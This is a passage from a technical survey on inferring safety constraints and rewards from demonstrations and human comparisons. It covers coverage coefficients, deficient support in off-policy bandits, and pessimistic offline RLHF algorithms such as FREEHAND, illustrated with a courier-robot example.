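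$$\{\,\xi : \text{cost}(\xi) < \text{cost}(\xi^*) \text{ and } \xi \text{ obeys all the known rules}\,\}$$

So avoidance is informative only where breaking the rule would have helped the agent reach its goal. Suppose the courier robot did follow a rule about where it could drive. If the playground path were the fastest route and the robot still took the main road, the rule would have to forbid something on the playground path. But that path is slower, so the robot would avoid it with or without a rule.

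Chou and colleagues illustrate the method on a grid of 25 cells, where any combination of cells might be forbidden. That makes 2²⁵ possible rules, or about 34 million. The table shows how many remain after each demonstration:

| Demonstrations | Rules left, using the safe paths alone | Rules left, adding the inferred unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
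| 4 | 256 | 3 |

No further demonstration could narrow the last three candidates down to one, because they differ over two cells and no task has a better path that passes through only one of those cells.

Chou and colleagues also prove a limit on what any learner can infer this way. A path into the middle of a forbidden area must first cross its edge, so when the demonstrator avoids that path, the learner can infer only that something along it is forbidden. If the system moves at most a distance Δ*x* in one step, the learner can be certain only about states within Δ*x* of the edge. A demonstration can also contain no information about a hazard. If the demonstrator is minimizing distance, no path is shorter than a straight line, so driving straight past a hazard reveals nothing about it.

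Human demonstrators complicate this because they are rarely optimal. When people steered a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated paths that scored more than 10% better than the demonstration on the task objective as certainly unsafe, and those with closer scores as possibly unsafe. The errors were larger than in their other experiments.

The same condition appears in optimisation theory. Suppose a rule requires *c*(*s*, *a*) ≤ 0, and let λ be the rate at which the demonstrator's total reward would rise if someone relaxed the rule slightly. Under standard conditions, an optimal demonstration satisfies

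$$\lambda \, c(s,a) = 0$$

If the demonstrator stays well within the limit, *c*(*s*, *a*) is negative, so λ must be zero and the rule has no local effect on the demonstrator's behaviour.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, combine this condition with a model of the robot's movements, which they learn from safe demonstrations. The model generates alternatives that would have earned more reward, and the software treats them as likely violations without anyone carrying them out. In simulation, the method led to safer behaviour than earlier offline methods, which also needed recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. However, the alternatives are all close to the demonstrations, so the method gives little evidence about distant hazards.

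### Several tasks and several people

Kim and colleagues point out that you cannot tell from demonstrations which of two rules is right if the rules differ only in states the expert never visits. With data from one task, software often infers a rule that forbids everything the expert did not do. Data from several tasks in the same environment can help, because different tasks give the expert reasons to visit different states.

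One test used a simulated robot in a maze whose walls it could pass through for a penalty. From one task, the software inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. When it learned from all ten tasks together, it inferred roughly the right walls. Inferring a separate rule from each task and then combining the rules did not work.

Recovering a rule everywhere can take many tasks. Kim and colleagues prove a condition that requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are combinations of state and action. Each expert must also be able to earn a higher reward by breaking the rule. For a courier with 100 locations and four possible moves at each, that means 400 experts. Kim and colleagues consider this too demanding and prove a weaker guarantee. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, enough demonstrated tasks can keep average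 violations low even though parts of the rule remain unknown. This guarantee does not cover a new kind of task that leads the agent to different states.

These methods also assume that the expert's reward is known. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still makes this assumption, but *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) does not. According to Kim and colleagues, the 2023 method assumes that any unseen behaviour is unsafe and limits the new policy to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour, so the policy may do very badly on new tasks. For the courier, the method would allow both roads and rule out the canal. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) look for a balance between this caution and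 rewarding steps that might be unsafe.

People's labels can reveal a shared rule even when the agents in the recordings do not follow it. Lin and Brown study crowds whose members want different things but agree on safety. User *z* has the reward

$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a)$$

where the shared part is −*K* for an unsafe action and zero otherwise. In a run of *L* steps, personal tastes can favour an unsafe run over a safe one by at most 2*L* times the largest personal reward, ignoring signs. If *K* is larger than that, every user prefers the safe run, and Lin and Brown prove that a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons will prefer it too.

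One method learns the behaviours that different users like, then trains a policy to choose among them for a new task. Across six simulated environments, two versions of the method reduced safety violations to 2% and 3% of the number under a policy trained only on the task. Their task performance was 0.92 and 0.93, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and a method given the true safety reward scores 1.

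Lin and Brown achieved this by including plenty of unsafe behaviour in the data. For each goal, they trained one agent with a safety penalty and one without, and pooled the two training histories. The simulated judges could therefore compare safe runs with unsafe ones. If every recording had been safe, the judges' comparisons could not have revealed how large the penalty was, or even that it existed.

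### Films that nobody was shown

Recommender systems have a similar problem. A film service's logs show how people responded to the films it recommended, but they contain no direct evidence about films it never recommended. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) calls these gaps blind spots and shows how they can mislead attempts to improve recommendations.

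Suppose the service wants to use the logs to estimate how well a new policy π would do. The behaviour policy π₀ recommended film *yᵢ* in situation *xᵢ* and received the reward *rᵢ*. A standard estimate reweights the *n* logged rewards:

$$\hat{R}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

If the new policy would recommend a film twice as often as the old one, each logged response to it counts double. But a film the old policy never recommended has no logged responses and adds nothing to the sum, which amounts to assuming its reward is zero.

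For example, suppose rewards range from −1 to 0. A good policy recommends only films that appear in the logs and earns −0.1 on average. A bad policy recommends unlogged films 60% of the time and earns −1 from them, and earns −0.25 from the rest. Its true average is

$$0.6 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times (-0.25) = -0.7$$

The estimate omits the first term and gives −0.1, so the two policies appear equally good. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that this problem persists even with unlimited data. In the worst case, the loss is at least the range of possible rewards multiplied by the largest share of choices that any candidate policy gives to unlogged actions.

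The estimate also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted rewards from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0, the quality of the learned policies fell sharply. The shift should not change which policy is best, but it changed the assumed reward for unlogged actions from the worst possible to the best possible.

Sachdeva and colleagues note that services tend to avoid actions with low rewards, to limit the effect of data collection on users. Bad recommendations are therefore especially likely to be missing from the data, much as hazards are missing from a skilled robot's recordings. In a large catalogue, good films can easily be missing too.

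They compared three remedies on simulated logs made from image-classification and credit-card data. Forbidding unlogged actions worked poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best ones. Predicting the missing rewards from the logged ones worked well with a good prediction model, but less well when they withheld relevant features from it. Limiting how often the new policy could take unlogged actions was the most dependable remedy.

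In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) propose trying the unlogged actions and relying on the logs for the rest. For a film service, at worst, a trial produces a few poor recommendations. To run such a trial, the courier's makers would have to send the robot across the playground, which is what the user most wants to prevent.

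## How coverage is measured and how much of it learning needs

Before sending a robot somewhere new, its makers can calculate how far their existing recordings fall short. Theorists measure this shortfall with coverage coefficients, which compare what a new policy would do with what the recordings contain. A theorem requires more comparisons when the coefficient is larger, and guarantees nothing when it is infinite. The choice of definition matters a great deal, since for the courier's canal path one common coefficient is infinite and another is 2.6.

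### Ratios between a new policy and the data

Let π be a new policy and μ the behaviour policy. The most common concentrability coefficient, the step ratio, compares how often the two reach a state *s* and take an action *a* there at step *h*, and keeps the worst case:

$$C_{\text{step}}(\pi) = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{\text{chance that } \pi \text{ reaches } s \text{ and takes } a \text{ at step } h}{\text{the same chance for } \mu}$$

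The trajectory ratio does the same for complete runs:

$$C_{\text{traj}}(\pi) = \max_{\tau} \frac{\Pr_{\pi}(\tau)}{\Pr_{\mu}(\tau)}$$

In the four-route example, each run is a single choice, so the two ratios are equal. A policy that always takes the main road, which appears in 90% of the recordings, has a ratio of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. A policy that always takes the back street, which appears in 10%, has a ratio of 1/0.1 = 10. A policy that splits its runs evenly between the two roads has a ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5, because only the worst-covered choice counts. The ratio is infinite for any policy that uses the playground or canal path, even once in a thousand deliveries.

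All-policy coverage means a single finite limit on the ratio holds for every policy the robot could follow. Single-policy coverage only requires the ratio to be finite for one policy, usually the best one. The courier's recordings cover any policy that keeps to the two roads, but no others.

Che considers all-policy coverage a strong requirement, because in a game such as Go almost every position is reachable under some policy. Data spread evenly over all states and actions would meet the requirement, but the coefficient would then grow with the number of states. For a courier with 100 locations and four possible moves at each, every combination of location and move would make up 1/400 of the data, so a policy certain to produce one of these combinations at a given step would have a ratio of 400. Single-policy coverage is more realistic, and pessimistic algorithms can work with it because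 they avoid policies that the data cover poorly.

Coverage can also be measured over features instead of states. Feature coverage, in Che's definition, requires the recorded features to vary in every direction. The courier's recordings fail this test because no run crosses a playground. Che notes that feature coverage is enough for ordinary prediction problems if the model can represent the right answer, but not for offline reinforcement learning, which also requires information about which sequence of actions leads to the reward.

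### A coefficient for preferences

The ratios above treat the canal path as a complete unknown, although comparisons between the two roads reveal how much the user minds noise. To take account of such links, Zhan and colleagues define a coefficient that depends on the reward class 𝒢, the set of reward functions that the makers are willing to consider. For a candidate reward *r* in this class, let *e*(τ) = *R*\*(τ) − *r*(τ) be its error on a run. The coefficient is

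$$C_{\text{pref}} = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi,\; \tau' \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[e(\tau) - e(\tau')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu_0,\; \tau' \sim \mu_1}\big[(e(\tau) - e(\tau'))^2\big]}}\right\}$$

The denominator is the typical size of the candidate's error on the pairs that people compared. The distributions μ₀ and μ₁ supply the two runs in each pair, and for the courier both are the recorded runs. Enough comparisons make the error on these pairs small.

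The numerator is the amount by which the candidate underestimates how much more reward the new policy earns than a reference behaviour, μ_ref. A reference is needed because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Only underestimates count, because Zhan and colleagues designed the coefficient for a pessimistic algorithm that already guards against overestimates.

The supremum, written "sup", gives the value for the worst candidate in the class, the one whose error about the new policy is largest relative to its error on the compared pairs. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the coefficient from being negative.

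Zhan and colleagues recommend using the recorded runs as the reference. The coefficient is then at most the square root of the trajectory ratio, and it is zero for a policy that behaves exactly like the recorded agent.

For the courier, suppose a candidate's noise weight is wrong by *u* and its playground weight by *v*. Two random recorded runs differ by one unit of noise in 18% of pairs and never differ in metres of playground, so the denominator is √(0.18 *u*²) ≈ 0.42|*u*|. The recorded runs have an average noise of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, while the canal path has none. The candidate can therefore be wrong about the canal path's lead over the data by 1.1|*u*|, and the coefficient is

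$$\frac{1.1\,|u|}{\sqrt{0.18}\,|u|} \approx 2.6$$

The playground path adds 70*v* to the numerator and nothing to the denominator, so a candidate that is wrong only about playgrounds makes the coefficient infinite.

| New policy | Density ratio | Preference coefficient, separate score for each route | Preference coefficient, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, main road | 1.11 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
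| Always B, back street | 10 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Always C, playground path | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Always D, canal path | infinite | infinite | 2.6 |

With shared features, the canal path is nearly as well covered as the back street, even though the robot took the back street in a tenth of its runs and never took the canal path.

This coefficient is close to the inverse of the connectivity degree that Pukdee and colleagues calculated for language-model data, except that it uses a new policy's behaviour instead of test cases.

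### A better agent gives worse coverage

In Zhan and colleagues' guarantee, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the coefficient. Suppose the makers keep training the courier for speed until it takes the main road in 99% of runs. Only about 20 in 1,000 random pairs now compare the two roads, down from 180. The average noise falls to 1.01, and the coefficient for the canal path becomes

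$$\frac{1.01}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.99 \times 0.01}} \approx 7.2$$

The makers therefore need about 7.7 times as many comparisons as before. At 100%, every pair shows the main road twice, and the coefficient is infinite.

The canal path's true lead over the main road is 1 point. With 1,000 random pairs from the original robot, the makers can estimate that lead with a standard error of about 0.17. The standard error rises to about 0.5 with 1,000 pairs from the improved robot, so the estimate could come out at 0 or 2.

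If pairs are chosen at random, the best mix of the two roads for ranking the canal path has the robot take the noisy back street in a third of its runs, which lowers the coefficient to 2. The makers can also discard pairs that show the same road twice, and would then need less than a fifth as many answers from the original robot's recordings. But if the robot has stopped using the back street altogether, every pair shows the same road and none are left to keep.

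These figures assume that the makers know where every route leads. When Zhan and colleagues drop this assumption, they add a coefficient that compares two sets of errors in the model of how the environment responds to actions: those along the new policy's runs and those along the recorded runs. The courier's makers know from a map that the canal path reaches the customer. A robot that learned its surroundings only from the recordings would have no evidence that the path leads there, even with a perfect estimate of how much the user dislikes noise.

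### Why long runs are harder to cover

Most agents make many choices in a run, and then the step ratio and the trajectory ratio can be far apart. When the makers divide a trajectory's probability under the new policy by its probability under the behaviour policy, the environment's factors cancel and leave

$$\frac{\Pr_{\pi}(\tau)}{\Pr_{\mu}(\tau)} = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_h \mid s_h)}{\mu(a_h \mid s_h)}$$

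where *H* is the number of steps. Suppose a longer delivery has ten legs, each with a main road and a back street, and on each leg the robot independently takes the main road 90% of the time. A policy that always takes the main road has a step ratio of 1.11 and a trajectory ratio of 1.11¹⁰, or about 2.9. A policy that always takes the back street has a step ratio of 10 and a trajectory ratio of 10¹⁰. The robot would produce such a run once in ten billion deliveries.

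Zhan and colleagues state that, in general, a step ratio of *C* allows a trajectory ratio as large as *C*ᴴ. In the example in their proof, the trajectory ratio is infinite because the new policy's run never appears in the data, even though each of its steps is well covered.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this exponential growth the curse of horizon. It affects any estimate of a new policy's reward that reweights whole recorded runs. The ratio stays moderate only if the new policy makes nearly the same choices as the old one at every step. A ratio of 1.1 at each step multiplies to 2.6 over ten steps and to almost 14,000 over a hundred.

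Jiang and Xie point out that some of these problems are intuitively easy. For example, if there is a single state with two actions and the recorded agent tosses a coin each time, a moderately large dataset is enough to show what each action does, yet reweighting whole runs would take an exponential amount of data. A better method takes advantage of the fact that all the sequences pass through the same state. If the courier's software recorded a reward for each leg, the makers could learn about the legs separately and add up the results. A hundred deliveries would include the back street about ten times on every leg, so the makers would not need ten billion deliveries.

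However, people who compare complete runs give one answer about the two total rewards instead of a reward for each leg. Whether step coverage is then enough depends on how the recorded robot made its choices.

### A case where step coverage fails

Suppose a delivery has two legs, each with a left-hand and a right-hand street. The robot always takes one left-hand street and one right-hand street to even out the wear on its wheels. The user prefers streets on one side and gives a run 1 point for every leg on that side, but the robot's makers don't know which side.

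| Run | Share of recorded runs | Reward if the user likes left | Reward if the user likes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then left | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Left twice | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| Right twice | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Each street appears in half of the runs, so no policy has a step ratio above 2. But every recorded run earns exactly 1 point whichever side the user likes, so every answer is a coin toss. Any policy's expected shortfalls under the two possible preferences add up to 2 points. Even after unlimited comparisons, the chosen policy must therefore lose, on average, at least 1 of the 2 available points under one of those preferences.

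This is a small version of the example Zhan and colleagues use to prove that step coverage is not always enough for learning from comparisons of runs. Their result holds for any limit above 1 on the step ratio, even if the learner knows that the reward is a sum over steps. This example also has features that move together, since a left turn on one leg always comes with a right turn on the other.

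Zhan and colleagues prove separately that the extra error from a large trajectory ratio can be unavoidable. In their proof, a run that might be the best one makes up a share 1/*C* of the data. The user's reward for it is slightly above or slightly below the reward for the common run, and the learner has to find out which. As *C* grows, fewer pairs include the rare run. With enough comparisons *N*, no method can guarantee an error smaller than order √((*C* − 1)/*N*). Here the reward is for the run as a whole and need not be a sum over steps, so the learner cannot infer it from other runs.

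### A case where step coverage is enough

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove that a pessimistic algorithm can learn from comparisons of complete runs with an error of order

$$H^2 \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}(\pi^*)}{n}}$$

multiplied by constants that depend on the preference model, where π\* is the best policy and *n* is the number of comparisons. The trajectory ratio does not appear. Apart from those constants, doubling the length of the runs means that the makers need 16 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy, which is a lot but far less than exponential growth would require.

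The proof assumes that a run's reward is the sum of its step rewards, each between 0 and 1. Both runs in every pair must come independently from one behaviour policy, and that policy must be Markov, meaning that its choice at each step depends only on the current state. The learner's reward class must contain the true reward. The learner also has a class of value functions, which predict the reward still to come, and this class must be Bellman complete. This means that when the learner uses any function in the class to calculate values one step earlier, the result must also be in the class. Che points out that enlarging the class can break this condition, because each added function brings a new result that the class must contain.

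The central step in the argument is an inequality about a candidate reward's error *e*:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e]\big)^2 \le H \, C_{\text{step}}(\pi) \, \mathrm{Var}_{\mu}(e)$$

Comparisons of recorded runs limit the variance on the right side of the inequality, which in turn limits the error about the new policy on the left. In the ten-leg delivery, suppose a candidate's value for the back street is off by *u* on every leg. Always taking the back street means taking it nine more times than in the average recorded run, so the left side is 81*u*². The variance is 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 × *u*² = 0.9*u*², so the right side is 10 × 10 × 0.9*u*² = 90*u*². The bound holds narrowly, and it does not use the ten-billion trajectory ratio.

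The inequality also applies to Zhan and colleagues' coefficient. If both runs in each pair come from the same Markov policy and the recorded runs are the reference, the square of their coefficient is at most *HC*/2. For the ten-leg delivery, the coefficient is about 6.7, while the square root of the trajectory ratio is 100,000. So their coefficient can be small even for long runs if each run's reward is the sum of the rewards at its steps.

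In the two-leg example, the inequality fails for a candidate that favours left when the user prefers right. The candidate's error is the same on every recorded run, so the variance is zero, but it is badly wrong about going left twice. The example can meet all of Ren and Xie's conditions except the one about the behaviour policy. The wheel-saving robot's second choice depends on its first, whereas a Markov policy that took each street half the time would make the two choices independently. It would go left twice in a quarter of its runs and right twice in another quarter, and comparisons between those runs would soon show which direction the user prefers.

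Under a Markov policy, the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so it is positive whenever each of those is. Good step coverage therefore rules out gaps in trajectory coverage, and because the reward is additive, the learner can learn it without seeing the rare runs.

The makers could try to restore the guarantee by adding the previous street to the robot's state. The wheel-saving robot would then follow a Markov policy, but it would never go left after arriving by the left-hand street, so the step ratio for going left twice would be infinite. Under both theorems, these recordings are not enough.

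| Result | Recorded runs | Reward | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step coverage can fail | Later choices may depend on earlier ones | Sum over steps | A large loss can remain after unlimited comparisons |
| The trajectory ratio can be a real cost | Later choices may depend on earlier ones | Any function of the whole run | Error of order at least √((*C* − 1)/*N*) |
| Step coverage is enough | Independent runs of one Markov policy | Sum over steps | Error of order *H*²√(*C*/*n*), times preference constants |

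Real datasets can easily break the Markov condition. Suppose one robot always goes left then right, and another always goes right then left. Each follows a Markov policy if its state includes which leg of the route it is on, but their pooled recordings match the wheel-saving robot's exactly. An agent's training history also pools runs from many versions of the agent. Recordings can also break the condition if they omit something the agent reacted to, such as the weather. A perfect cancellation like the one in the example would be unusual, but a low step ratio for pooled data does not rule it out.

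### When a run counts only if every step succeeds

Adding up step rewards is a strong assumption, and Ren and Xie show how much depends on it. They consider tasks in which each step either succeeds or fails and the run is worth 1 point if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. The reward is then a product:

$$R(\tau) = r_1(s_1,a_1) \times r_2(s_2,a_2) \times \cdots \times r_H(s_H,a_H)$$

For these tasks, the number of recorded runs that any method needs may grow like 2ᴴ, where *H* is the number of steps, even when every action has predictable results and the step ratio is at most 2. With *n* runs, the worst-case expected shortfall is at least ¼(1 − *n* × 2¹⁻ᴴ). In a 20-step task, the learner needs more than 260,000 runs to get this shortfall below 1/8.

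For example, a lock with 20 switches might open only if every switch is in the right position. Someone who sets the switches at random tries each position of each switch half the time, so step coverage is excellent, but only about one attempt in a million opens the lock. The failed attempts give almost no clue about which switches were wrong.

Ren and Xie prove this for data that label each run with its outcome, but not for comparisons. But in the lock example, comparisons would be no easier to learn from. Two failed attempts have the same reward, so under the Bradley–Terry model the user chooses between them at random.

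Some tasks with nonadditive rewards are still learnable. Ren and Xie give a guarantee that does not grow exponentially in *H* when two further coefficients are small and the reward has a suitable step-by-step structure. One coefficient measures how much information about the step rewards remains in the final outcome. The other measures how much remains when the learner calculates values by working backwards through the task.

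Even with additive rewards, a learner can need more data if it gets only one label per run. Ren and Xie prove that when the label is a noisy score of the run's total reward, the learner can need on the order of *H*⁴/ε² runs to come within ε of the best policy. For learners that see a reward at every step, the corresponding lower bound from earlier work is *H*³/ε². The extra factor of *H* arises even when the data cover everything well, because the learner sees one number per run instead of *H* separate rewards.

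### What a finite coefficient leaves open

The canal path's coefficient of 2.6 is only as reliable as the reward class used to compute it. If the makers leave playgrounds out of their features, the playground path's coefficient falls from infinity to 2.6, the same as the canal path's, and the most harmful route looks well covered. Zhan and colleagues and Ren and Xie all assume that the class contains the true reward, and neither coefficient shows when it is missing.

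Che lists a similar dependence for learners that observe rewards directly. Coverage of a single policy is enough if the environment's rewards and transitions are both linear in known features, but not if the learner can assume only that its function class represents the values of one policy.

The coefficients are also calculated without the labels, so they don't reflect bias in the user's choices. If the user favours whichever road looks familiar, the canal path's coefficient is still 2.6, and further comparisons make the makers more confident in a wrong noise weight.

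Finally, the constants in the guarantees can be enormous. Zhan and colleagues' requirement grows with the square of

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\text{smallest slope of the preference curve}}$$

over all the gaps in reward that the class allows. For the logistic curve, κ is about *e* raised to the power of the largest gap. If candidate rewards can place two routes 2 points apart, κ² is about 91. If the gap can be 7 points, the true difference between the canal and playground paths, κ² is about 1.2 million.

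Ren and Xie's preference constants have the same source. With the standard Bradley–Terry model and step rewards between 0 and 1, the required number of comparisons includes a factor of about 44,000 for runs of 10 steps and 970 million for runs of 20. Step coverage therefore avoids the exponential growth that comes from covering whole trajectories, but the bound still grows exponentially because the judge's choice becomes nearly certain when the difference in reward is large. Making the judge less sensitive to reward would slow this growth, but each answer would then be closer to random. These are worst-case figures, and far fewer comparisons may be enough when the gaps between recorded runs are small.

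Asking people about single actions can avoid the largest constants. Zhan and colleagues analyse judges who compare two actions in the same state by the total reward still available after each. The gaps between actions are then differences in advantage, which can stay small even when the totals for whole runs are large. Their guarantee needs data that include the states the best policy visits and the actions it takes there, and the alternative in each pair must range over all the available actions. The makers can choose which actions to ask the user about, but the states still come from the robot's recorded runs.

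## What pessimism guarantees when coverage is incomplete

The courier's makers have to choose a policy even though their data don't show how much the user minds playgrounds. If they maximise the fitted reward, they may choose a route that the reward model overrates. They can guard against this with pessimism, which means choosing the policy whose value is highest under the least favourable reward that fits the data.

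### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose 100 options are equally good, and the estimate of each one's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 100 is about 2.5 too high on average. Picking the highest estimate favours options whose value is overestimated, and the options with the least data have the largest errors.

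Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a choice among three "arms", or actions with uncertain rewards. The numbers below are invented to match the pattern in their illustration:

| Arm | True reward | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 5 to 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 1 to 17 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6 to 7 |

Someone who trusts the estimates picks arm 2 and loses 6 points compared with the best arm. A pessimist picks arm 3, whose interval has the highest lower end, and loses 1.3. Let *R*⁻ be the lower end of an interval, *a*\* the best arm and *â* the pessimist's choice. If every interval contains the true reward, then

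$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(a^*)$$

The first inequality holds because the chosen arm is worth at least its lower end, and the second because no other arm has a higher lower end. The loss is therefore at most 8 − 5 = 3, however little anyone knows about arm 2.

An agent that learns online usually does the opposite, as Steier explains, adding a bonus to uncertain actions so that it will try them and find out what they are worth. An offline learner never finds out, so the same bonus would only make it choose badly supported actions with confidence. Pessimistic value iteration, a standard offline algorithm, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at each step as it works backwards through the task.

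Maximising a learned reward also amplifies its systematic errors, which more data of the same kind would not remove. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. In one example, training on the learned reward makes acceptable outputs rarer, even though the reward looked predictive before training.

### The FREEHAND algorithm

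Zhan and colleagues apply pessimism to comparisons of complete runs in an algorithm called FREEHAND. It has three steps:

1. Fit a reward *r̂* to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep the set ℛ of all rewards in the reward class 𝒢 whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the log-likelihood of *r̂*.
3. Choose the policy

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( J(\pi; r) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)] \Big)$$

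Here *J*(π; *r*) is the average reward that policy π earns under *r*, and μ_ref is the reference behaviour. With the courier's 1,000 answers and a margin of 2, step 2 keeps every reward that places the main road between about 0.68 and 1.36 points above the back street. Step 3 finds the worst case separately for each policy, so the reward least favourable to the canal path may differ from the one least favourable to the main road.

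The algorithm subtracts the reference because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward. If the scores had no limits, every policy's worst case would be minus infinity. Limits help only a little. If all scores must lie between −5 and 2, for example, even unlimited comparisons of A with B cannot rule out that the main road is worth −4 and the back street −5, so the worst case for the main road stays 5 points below its true value. But the main road's lead over the recorded runs is 0.1 points under every reward consistent with the comparisons, because the subtraction cancels the overall level.

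Step 3 is hard to compute in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the strict limit on likelihood with a penalty, then adjusting the policy and the reward in turn. *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) develops a practical algorithm of this kind that also learns how the environment responds to actions. The algorithm was competitive with other recent methods on eight simulated robot-arm tasks. But its guarantee includes a term for how far the policies it tries during training stray from the data, and good coverage of the best policy does not by itself keep that term small.

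### What the guarantee contains

Let π_tar be any target policy that the makers would like to match. Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}; r^*) - J(\hat\pi; r^*) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{c\; C_{\text{pref}}^2\; \kappa^2\; \log\big(\mathcal{N}/\delta\big)}{N}}$$

The left side is how much worse the chosen policy is than the target under the user's true reward. On the right side, *c* is a fixed constant and the other terms are:

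| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *C*_pref | The preference coefficient from the previous section, which is larger when the comparisons cover the target less well |
| κ | The slope constant from the previous section, which is large when some choices are nearly certain |
| log 𝒩 | The complexity of the reward class, which for linear rewards grows roughly with the number of features |
| δ | The acceptable chance that the guarantee fails |
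| *N* | The number of comparisons, which must quadruple to halve the bound |

The proof follows the same reasoning as the three-arm example. With high probability, the true reward is in the set ℛ, so the chosen policy's true lead over the reference is at least its worst-case lead. Step 3 picked the policy with the largest worst-case lead, so the chosen policy's worst-case lead is at least the target's. The target's worst-case lead is smaller than its true lead by at most *C*_pref times the typical error on the compared pairs. This error shrinks as people make more comparisons.

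The makers do not have to name a target in advance, because the guarantee holds for every policy that the data cover. If the data do not cover the best policy, the guarantee still holds against the best policy they do cover. When the target is the reference, the coefficient is zero, so the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference, which is another reason to use the recorded runs as the reference.

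An earlier version for linear rewards comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. In the linear case, the worst case has a formula:

$$\text{worst-case lead} = (\bar\phi_\pi - v)\cdot\hat\theta \;-\; f\,\big\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\big\|$$

The first part is the policy's estimated lead over the reference, where φ̄_π is the policy's average features, *v* is the reference's features and θ̂ is the fitted weights. The second part is a penalty, which is large if the policy differs from the reference in a feature that rarely differs between compared pairs. The matrix Σ measures how much the compared pairs differ in each feature, λ is a small constant that keeps the formula defined, and *f* shrinks as people make more comparisons.

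Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four actions in which maximising the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are collected. The pessimistic version's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the same kind of confidence set and worst-case objective for language models.

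### The courier under pessimism

Suppose the makers run FREEHAND with unlimited comparisons of A and B, scores between −5 and 2, and the recorded runs as the reference. The table shows each policy's lead over the recorded runs, which earn 0.9 points on average:

| Policy | True lead | Worst case, separate score for each route | Worst case, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, main road | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
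| Always B, back street | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Always C, playground path | −5.9 | −6.9 | −5.9 |
| Always D, canal path | 1.1 | −6.9 | 1.1 |

With separate scores, the robot takes the main road. This route avoids the playground but earns 1 point less per delivery than the canal path. More comparisons of A and B cannot recover that point, because some consistent reward always scores the canal path at −5 and the main road at 2.

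With shared features, the robot takes the canal path and still avoids the playground. The 1,000 comparisons are enough for this. With a margin of 2, the weight on noise is between about −1.36 and −0.68, so the canal path's worst-case lead is 1.1 × 0.68 ≈ 0.75, compared with 0.07 for the main road.

The robot would make the same choices for a different user who loved watching it cross the playground, since that user's comparisons of A and B would look the same. Pessimism therefore protects the makers from a gap in the feedback without teaching them what the user prefers there. Learning that requires feedback that distinguishes between the consistent rewards. OPRIDE, Yang and colleagues' method for choosing which recordings to compare, uses pessimism to shortlist policies that could still be the best. In a separate step, it selects for comparison the two whose difference in value varies most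 across the consistent rewards.

The protection also depends on which worst case the makers guard against. Jiang and Xie point out that maximising the worst-case reward can lead to a different choice from minimising the worst-case regret, the shortfall from whatever policy would have been best. With separate scores, if the main road were worth −4 points and one of the paths 2, always taking the main road would mean a regret of 6. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret, about 4.4, takes the main road in 37% of runs and each of the two paths in 32%, so a robot following it would cross the playground on nearly a third of its deliveries.

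Some pessimistic algorithms, such as FREEHAND, find the worst case for each whole policy. Others lower the estimated values of individual actions and then choose the actions that still look best. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) shows that the second approach can give worse policies from the same information.

### Bad algorithms and missing information

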